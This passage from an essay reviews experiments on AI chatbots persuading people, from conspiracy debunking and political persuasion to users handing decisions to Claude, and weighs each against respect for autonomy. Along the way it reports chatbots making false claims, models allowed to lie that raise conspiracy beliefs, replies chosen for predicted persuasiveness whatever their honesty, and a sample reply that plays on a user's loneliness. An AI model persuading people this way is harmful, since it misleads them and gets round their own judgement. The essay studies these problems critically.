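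Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the conclusions would change. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said in the same article that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Those experiments are better reassurance than any reanalysis of the old data, because a merging error in that data could not affect results from new participants.

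On 29 September 2026 the authors posted corrected files in a new version of their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The screened samples are now 748 and 1,346 people, a total of 2,094, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The archive doesn't record what *Science* decided after its evaluation, so the claim that the conclusions hold rests on the authors' reanalysis and on replications.

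Removing about 4% of the records could hardly erase a gap of 12 to 17 points, and later debunking dialogues have changed other beliefs too. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the same team reports that belief fell substantially among 1,224 believers. Belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 American election also fell in Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026). The 2024 article's explanation of the effect was always more doubtful than the effect itself.

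### Taking the treatment apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) returned to that explanation in *Just the Facts* with two new experiments. In the first, 1,290 believers talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the treatment. In the second, 903 believers received the standard dialogue, a single message or an unrelated conversation, all from the newer GPT-5.2. Participants began fairly convinced, with an average belief rating of about 81.

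| Experiment | Condition | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | Nothing: three rounds, with instructions to persuade | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Inform only | Instructions to give accurate information about the evidence, without trying to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | Short replies | About half as many words | 137 | 13.8 |
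| 1 | Aim disclosed | Participants read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
| 1 | Debate | Participants read that they and the AI would try to persuade each other | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | No facts | Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Evidence left out of the rated sentence | The sentence stated the theory without the participant's reasons | 164 | 13.3 |
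| 1 | Belief rated earlier | Participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | One tailored message, with no chance to reply | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated dialogue | A chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or medical care | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the no-facts version clearly did worse than the standard dialogue. Its system prompt ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, but required the model to make clear that it considered the theory false. The model relied on stories, analogies and feelings instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think of people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. These conversations contained fewer than one specific factual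 claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points, but some of that might have happened anyway, since belief in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points after conversations about pets or firefighters.

Disagreement from a warm, fluent chatbot apparently wasn't what made people give up their theories. But, as the authors acknowledge, forbidding evidence removes facts, sources and precision all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these is needed to change a believer's mind. A model barred from giving reasons may also converse badly. If someone explains why she suspects the moon landings were faked and the model responds by talking about the astronauts' families, she could reasonably conclude that it has no answer.

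Dropping the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference. The inform-only system prompt called for the key evidence about the theory, why particular claims were true or false, and what followed for the theory as a whole. The model still told people that their theory was wrong, because the evidence was against it, but it did far less to build rapport. Belief fell by 11.6 points. If the museum wanted to correct the woman's view of the moon landings, it could apparently instruct its chatbot to answer accurately, without telling it to persuade, and lose little effectiveness.

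The version that disclosed the AI's aim is more relevant to autonomy. In the standard version, the researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI "can engage around complicated topics" and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental," but they used its system prompt to instruct it to talk participants out of their belief. By Habermas's standard, that was concealed strategic action. When the researchers disclosed the aim, belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the standard version was well within the range of chance.

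That result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. Participants who were told that the AI aimed to persuade them also read that it was neutral, because the researchers added a sentence about the persuasive aim without changing the rest of the text. Some may have believed the claim of neutrality instead. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the full effect. The estimate for disclosure ranges from a slight gain to a loss of about 6 points, so disclosure probably doesn't eliminate the chatbot's effect but might weaken it considerably. The same caution applies to the other conditions that made "no difference."

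Two further analyses support the importance of evidence. In the first, the researchers had a language model rate the persuasive strategies in the chatbot's opening messages. Belief tended to fall more when these messages rebutted the participant's specific claims or cited sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not linked to larger falls. In the second, participants whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them, and they overwhelmingly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Those whose belief hadn't fallen complained of thin evidence or bias. These are correlations, and people aren't always right about what changed their minds, but both analyses agree with the experiment.

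In these conversations, the chatbot claimed, among other things, that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. The museum prints the same point in its leaflet, so the question is what the conversation added.

### One message in place of the conversation

Participants in the single-message condition still described their theory and evidence in writing, and GPT-5.2 received everything they wrote. The system prompt was the same as for the full dialogue, except for an added instruction not to end with a question. Each participant read one reply and then rated the belief again.

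Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message, compared with 14.6 after the full dialogue. After adjusting for the control group's small drop, the single message's effect was an estimated 79% of the dialogue's. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so the remaining rounds may have contributed anywhere from nothing to about two-fifths of the total effect. Any contribution could have come from the extra material, since the full dialogue contained three AI messages. *Just the Facts* concludes that dialogue isn't necessary for a large effect, though it may add to one.

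This condition falls between a leaflet and a conversation. The message is one-way, because the participant can't question it, but it responds to what the participant wrote beforehand. If the woman had written about the rippling flag and the missing stars, the message would address both. But if reading it made her think of radiation for the first time, she would have no way to ask about it, like any reader of a leaflet.

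The Socratic case for dialogue holds that a persuader should find out what the other person thinks and respond to it, and that the person should be able to raise further objections. These two ideas usually go together, but this experiment separated them. Removing the chance to raise further objections reduced the persuasive effect by at most a modest share.

About 5% of people who began the full dialogue left before the final rating, compared with fewer than 1% in the single-message group. Technical faults explain some of these departures, but the gap remains after excluding them. The researchers found that their results hold even if everyone who left kept their old belief, so the departures don't undermine the statistical findings. Still, a conversation asks more of people than a message does, and some would rather not have one.

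### A fact sheet that replied to nobody

The Star reported that the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, in a commentary on the 2024 article, asked whether the method would work against a theory so new that few facts existed to refute it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in two experiments, one in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Unlike the others, these experiments also compared a debunking dialogue with an ordinary one-way message.

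The analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the attack on Trump and 1,042 with such views of Kirk's murder. Half had at least five rounds of conversation with a Google model instructed to argue against their theory. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, with citations to news organisations such as the Associated Press, Fox News and CNN. The rest debated the merits of cats and dogs.

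The dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theory by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did in the Trump experiment, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than the unrelated conversation did, so the fact sheet alone seems to have lowered belief by only about one point more than that conversation.

This result is consistent with the single-message result if most of the benefit comes from addressing a person's actual reasons, and rather little from taking turns. The single message kept about four-fifths of the dialogue's effect, and it was a reply to what the participant had written. The fact sheet kept between an eighth and a fifth, and it was the same for everyone. Some people thought that Israel had Kirk killed, and others suspected a false-flag operation or a police cover-up, so no list of 15 points could address the particular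 evidence behind every theory. The fact sheet also only stated what was known and left readers to draw the conclusion, while the chatbot argued with them.

That reading is plausible but unproven, because the comparison spans different theories, models and lengths of conversation. A cleaner experiment would test one theory with a fixed set of facts, giving some people a generic message, some a tailored message and some a dialogue. A meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* offers some independent support for this reading. Corrections had larger effects when they directly addressed the belief that the researchers then measured, and when they examined details such as dates and numbers. A good leaflet can do both by sticking to one theory, but it can't find out which details bother a given reader.

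The evidence that the dialogue beat the fact sheet was also weaker on some questions than on others. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue's lead on whether there had been a cover-up was about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. In both experiments, trust in the official explanation rose no more after the dialogue than after the fact sheet. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue and nobody dropped out of the fact sheet. Under the most cautious assumptions about who left, the researchers couldn't rule out that the two formats did equally well.

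One clear advantage of the fact sheet was that somebody had checked it. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the chatbot wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the main analysis. Leaving them out made no real difference to the immediate effects, but a chatbot meant to correct false beliefs about the killing had still misinformed the people in them.

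The Trump experiment also suggests that facts may not account for all of a chatbot's effect on belief. Hardly anything was known about the gunman's motives that week, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It relied more on open questions, pointers to credible sources, and warnings that it was too early to draw conclusions. Belief in a plot still fell. One could call this a reasoned argument too, because "nobody knows yet" is a good reason to be less sure of a plot. It is a weaker reason to accept the official account, which fits the finding that trust in that account did not rise.

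### Reflection without an opponent

Writing out the reasons for a belief might weaken it before anyone replies, because people often discover gaps in an explanation when they try to set it down. Every participant in the standard procedure had to write out their reasons, so Costello and colleagues tested whether doing so had this effect. In one condition, people rated their belief before setting out their evidence in detail. They averaged 82.5, against 80.5 for people who rated it afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The fall in belief after the dialogue was about the same size as usual.

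However, listing the evidence for a belief is fairly comfortable. In street epistemology, which is less comfortable, the questioner asks how someone came to believe something and whether that method is reliable, without offering counterevidence. A chatbot using this technique has also weakened people's beliefs, but so did reflection without a chatbot. Some of the effect therefore came from reflection, and a page of well-chosen questions might prompt much of that reflection.

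This result is good news for someone who cares about autonomy, although it weakens the case for the chatbot. A person who reasons her way out of a belief by writing answers to a list of questions has been steered very little. Someone still chose the questions, which was also a problem with Koralus's tutor, but a printed list is the same for everyone, and anyone can see what it leaves out.

Prior conversation with other people seems to have made surprisingly little difference to how participants responded to the chatbot. *Just the Facts* asked them whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and discussed it with people who disagreed. Those who had were about as responsive to the chatbot as those who hadn't. Presumably those conversations contained little evidence, since few people can recall details such as how hot burning jet fuel makes steel or what the Apollo flag hung from.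 *Just the Facts* suggests that humans might do as well as the chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence.

### Who participants thought was speaking

Another possibility is that people defer to AI because they see it as unusually objective. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 955 people. Some believed they were talking with a human expert, although a language model wrote the replies, and their conspiracy beliefs fell by a comparable amount. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, concludes that the quality of the arguments, rather than the identity of the messenger, persuades people.

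The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the effect depends on awe of machines, but it doesn't show that the source's identity is irrelevant. People also tend to believe human experts, so both groups thought they were hearing from a source with some authority. To show that identity doesn't matter at all, the researchers would have needed a group who thought the same replies came from a stranger with no expertise, or from a source they might distrust, such as NASA's press office.

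Trust did make some difference in *Just the Facts*, which combined three experiments with 2,594 participants. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, but people with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by nearly 11 points. That seems about right for rational persuasion, where a listener should give some weight to the source and more to the argument.

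The deception in the experiment would be unacceptable outside it. If the museum told the woman that an astronomer was answering her, she would have good reason to object when she found out otherwise, even if every sentence about camera exposure was correct.

### What the participants could judge for themselves

These experiments support chatbots most strongly on the first of the four tests, whether the influence works through reasons the person can assess. Removing evidence removed most of the effect, but removing friendliness, length or the instruction to persuade did not. The effect was also somewhat larger among people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, although the researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation. A change in belief that lasts two months is also unlikely to be mere politeness, as when Callicles agreed with Socrates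 just to end the argument.

Responding to evidence is still different from being able to check it. The standard dialogue in the first *Just the Facts* experiment contained about 26 factual claims in 1,200 or so words, and participants rated their belief immediately afterwards, so they had to take many of the claims more or less on trust. That is often reasonable, but it means that a chatbot making false claims could persuade people in the same way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models they permitted to lie could raise conspiracy beliefs as well as lower them.

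Conversation may make people less likely to check what a chatbot tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong." If that holds for debunking, the part of the format that feels most respectful could also be making people less critical. A single message or a fact sheet avoids some of this risk because it feels less like talking to someone.

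The experiments provide little evidence on the second test, whether she can object and get an answer, because the effect they measured was a change in belief ratings. People don't value being able to answer back for its effect on ratings. Suppose the woman's rating drops from 80 to 65 after a single message that leaves her radiation worry untouched, and would also have dropped to 65 after a conversation that dealt with it. The ratings are identical, but after the message she still has an objection and nobody to put it to. Critics of dialogue therefore can't settle this test by pointing out that most of the effect remained without dialogue, and defenders can't settle it by citing the 20% fall. The fall shows that people responded to something in the conversation, and the evidence now suggests that it was mainly the relevant facts.

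Researchers could learn more from other measurements. They could count how often people raised a new objection in the second or third round, and whether the reply dealt with it. They could ask participants a week later to explain the missing stars to a sceptical friend, which is close to what Plato wanted. They could also show people the system prompt at the end and ask whether they stood by their new rating. The closest test to this so far is the aim-disclosed condition, where participants knew roughly what the chatbot was meant to do and most of the effect probably survived. However, they did not see its instructions, and they were warned beforehand rather than given a chance to reconsider afterwards.

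Participants had not really invited the persuasion either. They had signed up for paid online research without knowing it was about conspiracy theories, and in the standard version they read that the AI was neutral. That is tolerable in a time-limited study with ethical oversight, but it would be a poor model for a museum. A visitor who opens a chat window labelled "Argue with us about the moon landings" has agreed to much more than the participants had, and the experiments give no strong reason to think she would be harder to convince.

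The museum could also replace the chat window with cards on which visitors write what makes them doubt the landings, and post each visitor a single, carefully checked reply. If the result from *Just the Facts* carries over, that would achieve most of what a conversation achieves. The woman would have her answer about the flag and the stars on paper, so she could read it slowly and show it to someone who knows about cameras. Whether the museum had treated her as well as it could would then depend on whether anyone would read her reply if she wrote a second card, which the experiments didn't measure.

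## Why a chatbot persuades more in conversation than by a generic message

For conspiracy beliefs, one well-aimed reply achieved most of what a conversation did. On political questions, conversation has a clearer advantage. The best evidence comes from the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults rated statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and rated the statements again at the end. Between the ratings, most of them talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 stances. Participants could collect their fee after two turns or continue for up to ten, and on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

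Other participants read a single 200-word message instead. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

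A smaller study, Argyle et al. (2025), compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that neither customising the message nor letting people interact with the AI was much more effective than sending one generic message. A three-point gap is easy to miss in a smaller sample, so the two results may not conflict much.

The comparison didn't isolate the effect of dialogue, though, because the conversations contained far more text than the message. If the museum gave one visitor a paragraph about the moon landings and another a twenty-page booklet, the booklet might persuade more without any dialogue.

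### More claims, less accuracy

To find out what made some conversations more persuasive than others, the researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before arguing, did worse than that basic instruction, as did moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's own values. These two strategies are probably the closest to Plato's advice about fitting a speech to the listener's soul, so attentive listening probably doesn't explain the chatbots' success.

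Facts seem to have mattered more. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

Even so, the number of claims may not fully explain why conversation persuaded more than a single message. At 0.30 points per claim, conversation's lead of 2.94 points would require about ten extra claims, but the average conversation contained only 5.6 in total. This calculation is rough, because that average includes many weaker models and the 0.30 comes from comparing instructions, not formats. Still, the exchange itself may have added something, such as an answer to the one objection that was holding someone back.

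A model that makes more claims also tends to make more false ones. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims on average, and about 30% were inaccurate.

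The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from lying. When the researchers explicitly told a model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it can get right. Even so, people come away believing some of the false claims.

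One technique in these experiments closely resembles the case of the operator who tries a hundred phrasings and keeps the most persuasive, which counts as manipulation on Klenk's account. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. They then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, whether it was honest or manipulative. With freely available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

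Giving the model personal information in advance made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party affiliation. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. But models without this information could still read what people typed during the conversation, so the result doesn't show that responding to people adds little.

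### Expert persuaders against an AI at human speed

A correlation between claims and persuasion could have other causes, so it helps to test the effect of cutting the number of claims directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a question of British policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which.

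The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did.

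Then 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages with more facts, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Once the limits were in place, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

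People talked with the slowed AI for as many turns as with the fast one, but its replies were short and it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller, a drop of a little under a third, so most of the effect remained.

This is better evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlation, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since the slowed AI also made people wait. Ninety seconds is long enough to reread a message, notice a weak step and think of an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue against them.

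They looked for signs of this in a follow-up survey five to ten months later. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. It didn't, but both effects had mostly faded by then. The AI's had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With so little left to compare, the survey provides little evidence about how carefully people had been thinking.

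### People argue back less with an AI

Being able to reply helps people only if they do it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes a series of experiments, published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, that tested whether people do. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with another participant and others believed they were talking with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion.

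People who believed they were talking with an AI produced fewer objections to what they heard. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however," and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, people rated an AI as less persuadable than a human. Many said that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was effectively hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that changing another person's mind is satisfying, so people make the effort to argue with someone they might persuade, but not with an AI they believe won't change its mind. Arguing also strengthens people's existing beliefs by making them think of reasons for them, so people who don't argue are left more open to the other side.

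Three variations fit this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants explicitly aimed to persuade their partner. When participants read a message they couldn't answer, it was no more persuasive if they believed it came from an AI than if they believed it came from a person.

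The third variation suggests that the AI label matters because of how people use their chance to reply. The comparison was between an AI and a human in the same format, so it doesn't show that people are less critical of a chatbot than of a leaflet. Tomaino also gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and preferences about exercise are easier to shift than political convictions. The evidence therefore doesn't show that reduced counterarguing explains most of the three-point lead that conversation had over a 200-word message.

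Other research on the label is mixed. Dolan reports that in the debunking experiment, telling some people they were talking with a human expert made no difference. Perhaps people expect an expert to be as hard to persuade as an AI, in which case the two results agree. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which people who believed their opponent was an AI shifted their opinions more. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something about the arguments may have caused both the belief and the shift.

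A rival explanation is that people lower their guard because they misjudge the chatbot's purpose, not because they think argument is futile. Stanford (2025) describes work by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who found people more open to opposing policy positions when those positions came from an AI, apparently because people assume that an AI has no bias and isn't trying to persuade them. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be to tell people the chatbot's purpose, but that might change little if Tomaino is right, because they could know its purpose and still see no point in arguing with it.

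Either way, these results weaken the claim that dialogue engages people's own reasoning. That claim assumes that people who can answer back will. The woman who doubted the moon landings might type three paragraphs to a stranger who challenged her, but only "ok, I see" to a chatbot that wrote the same words. Her exchange with the chatbot would then be much like reading a leaflet, even though she could have argued with it.

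Counterarguing isn't the same as reasoning well, though. A person who answers every point with another reason for what she already thought may weigh the evidence better once she stops. Less counterarguing could therefore mean more thought or less, and counting the word "but" doesn't show which. A better test would vary the quality of the arguments as well as whether the source is labelled an AI. If people who think they are talking with an AI respond more to good arguments but not to poor ones, they are judging the arguments on their merits, whereas if they respond more to both, they are being less critical.

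People may be right to think that a chatbot can't be persuaded. MIT Sloan describes a study of management consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which a language model defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. A chatbot instructed to debunk a belief is no more open to persuasion. But the woman still has a reason to argue with it, because she might get an answer about radiation. People who treat argument as a contest they can't win give up that benefit.

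The museum could encourage visitors to object without misleading them. Announcing that the chatbot is open to persuasion, as the researchers did, would be a lie if its instructions never change. An honest notice might say that the chatbot won't change its position but will try to answer any objection. If a curator reads the objections every week, the notice could add this so that visitors know there is someone they can try to persuade.

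### Users who hand over the decision

The people in these experiments were facing a persuader, whether they knew it or not. Most people who open a chatbot want help, and some ask it to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The lead author was at Anthropic. Language models read the users' private conversations so that no researcher had to.

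The models graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

- The assistant may distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user may hand over value judgements. A conversation is "moderate" if she regularly treats the assistant as the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" if she systematically leaves moral judgement to it.
- The user may hand over actions that depend on her values, for example by sending messages to a partner that the assistant has scripted word for word.

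Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common, at about one in 1,300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people ask about their own lives.

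These grades measure only the risk of harm, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a scripted message because "it wasn't me." They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and no clear case of a user whose value judgements had been distorted. Both counts are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice seldom return to tell the chatbot, and someone whose judgements had been distorted might not notice.

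The grading was fairly rough. The model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Each grade is also based on a single conversation, so a user who asks a chatbot to make one small decision a day, in a new chat each time, could look perfectly independent.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a weakness in training assistants on users' immediate reactions, or that people may simply like to defer. A thumbs-up is a poor guide to whether people would endorse an influence if they understood it.

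Deferring can be reasonable, as it is with a good doctor, and people also hand decisions to horoscopes and advice columns. *Who's in Charge?* didn't compare chatbots with either. But someone who reads a published text has to do some of the thinking herself. She may read in an advice column that honesty matters in a marriage, but she still has to decide what that means for her own and find the words. A chatbot will do both if she asks. Dialogue can therefore draw on a person's judgement or make it unnecessary, depending a good deal on what she came for.

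### Better reasons, or more than anyone can check

The favourable explanation for the extra persuasion is that a conversation has time for more reasons, including the ones that matter to this particular person, and she changes her mind because she has heard a better case. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the results on political persuasion "a good thing." The unfavourable explanation is that she hears more claims than she can assess and gives way to their number.

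Several findings support the favourable reading. Facts persuaded better than stories or appeals to values, and telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI, participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. More text doesn't guarantee more persuasion. In the debunking experiments, the fact sheet barely changed people's beliefs, and a chatbot that wrote half as much did no worse.

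But the same experiments contain the best evidence for the unfavourable reading. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up." Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that argued against it.

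The pace makes this less surprising. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so people faced a new claim about every 23 seconds while also having to type replies. Each claim might count as rational persuasion on its own, but the 37 together hardly can, because nobody could inspect them all before the next reply arrived.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim might persuade them a little. More claims might make a person more likely to meet the argument she is most receptive to. Or people might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with good reasoning if the claims are true. The third is a shortcut that a liar could exploit equally well, and the study's data can't show which of the three explains the effect.

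Both readings are probably true, but of different people and topics. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory usually wants an answer to particular evidence. Many people's views on, say, a planning rule don't rest on particular evidence, so a long list of confident claims may be enough to persuade them. This would explain why relevance seems to matter most in the debunking experiments and volume in the political ones, but no experiment has tested it directly.

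Researchers could separate the two readings with measurements along these lines:

| Measurement | Result if relevant reasons do the work | Result if people get more claims than they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything the AI wrote to one person to somebody else, as an article | It persuades much less, because it answers another person's doubts | It persuades about as well |
| Keep the number of claims fixed, and aim them at the person's stated reasons or at the topic in general | Aimed claims persuade more | The two versions do about equally well |
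| Replace half the good arguments with poor ones of the same length | The effect falls sharply | The effect barely changes |
| Before the final rating, give people an hour and a search engine | The effect survives | The effect shrinks |
| A week later, ask people what changed their minds | They can name a reason and explain it | They remember a strong case, but not what was in it |

Existing experiments come close to only some of these. The single tailored message in the debunking research removed the later turns, but it also reduced the amount of text. The model told to fabricate information is the closest to a test of poor arguments, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show whether people would have noticed. Researchers could also vary the length of the AI's replies separately from the delay before them. If the delay alone reduced persuasion,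 people were probably using the time to think.

The hour with a search engine is the most useful measurement for judging respect for autonomy, because it gives people some of the time and information they need to decide whether they endorse the change. An operator could offer something like it without waiting for the experiment. The museum's chatbot could make one or two points at a time, link each to a source, and ask the woman whether she wants to go on. Judging by the slowed AI, it would lose perhaps a third of its persuasive effect.

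## Replies fitted to the individual

A persuader who makes only one or two points at a time has to choose which ones, and a chatbot can base that choice on the person it is talking to. This is called tailoring, and its forms deserve quite different moral judgements. A chatbot might respond to the reasons someone has given, fit its explanation to what she already knows, appeal to her values, or play on a trait, mood or weakness it has inferred from what she writes.

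Suppose the woman who doubts the moon landings tells the chatbot that the missing stars make her suspicious. She also mentions that she develops her own film, that she can't stand people looking down on factory workers, and that her family has stopped inviting her to dinner. The chatbot could use any of these details in its reply.

| What the reply uses | Reply | Does it work through reasons she can assess? | Would she endorse the method if she knew it? |
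|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated reason | The camera was set for sunlit ground, so the exposure was too short to capture stars. | Yes | Yes |
| Her knowledge | At 1/250 of a second, an aperture that suits sunlit dust leaves stars far too faint to register on film. | Yes, and she can check it with her own camera | Yes, if she can also ask for a simpler or fuller version |
| Her values | About 400,000 people worked on Apollo, many of them in factories. Calling it a fake calls them liars or fools. | Mostly not: it makes her want the landings to be real, but isn't evidence that they were | Perhaps, if the chatbot is open about what it is doing |
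| Her loneliness | Your family will find you easier to talk to once you let this go. | No | Almost certainly not |

The other two tests, whether she can object and whether she invited the attempt and can leave, depend more on the chat window than on the tailoring. She can type an objection to any of these replies or close the window. But the reply about her family makes objecting feel like choosing to stay lonely, and a lonely person may find it hard to leave a conversation. If she came to argue about the Moon, she invited answers to her reasons, not attempts to work out what she is missing at home.

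Fitting an explanation to someone's level is usually harmless, since people can't assess an explanation they can't follow. But a dishonest persuader who knows someone's level can also tell which errors they won't catch. Someone who has only taken photos with a phone, for example, is much less likely to notice a false claim about shutter speeds than someone who develops film.

### Answering the reasons she gave

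The writer of a generic leaflet has to guess what the woman doubts. A reply to her own reasons treats her belief as a conclusion she drew from them and might revise if they turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to think that such a reply respects her more than a generic message does. This kind of tailoring also has the best evidence behind it, which comes from the debunking experiments.

One objection is that people's stated reasons are often afterthoughts, and some surely are. If the woman believes the landings were a hoax because she distrusts the government, and only picked up the point about the stars later as something to say, answering that point misses her actual grounds. But a persuader who decides that her stated reasons aren't her real ones, and addresses her distrust without telling her, has stopped taking her at her word. It seems better to answer what she said and then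 ask whether anything else makes her doubt the landings.

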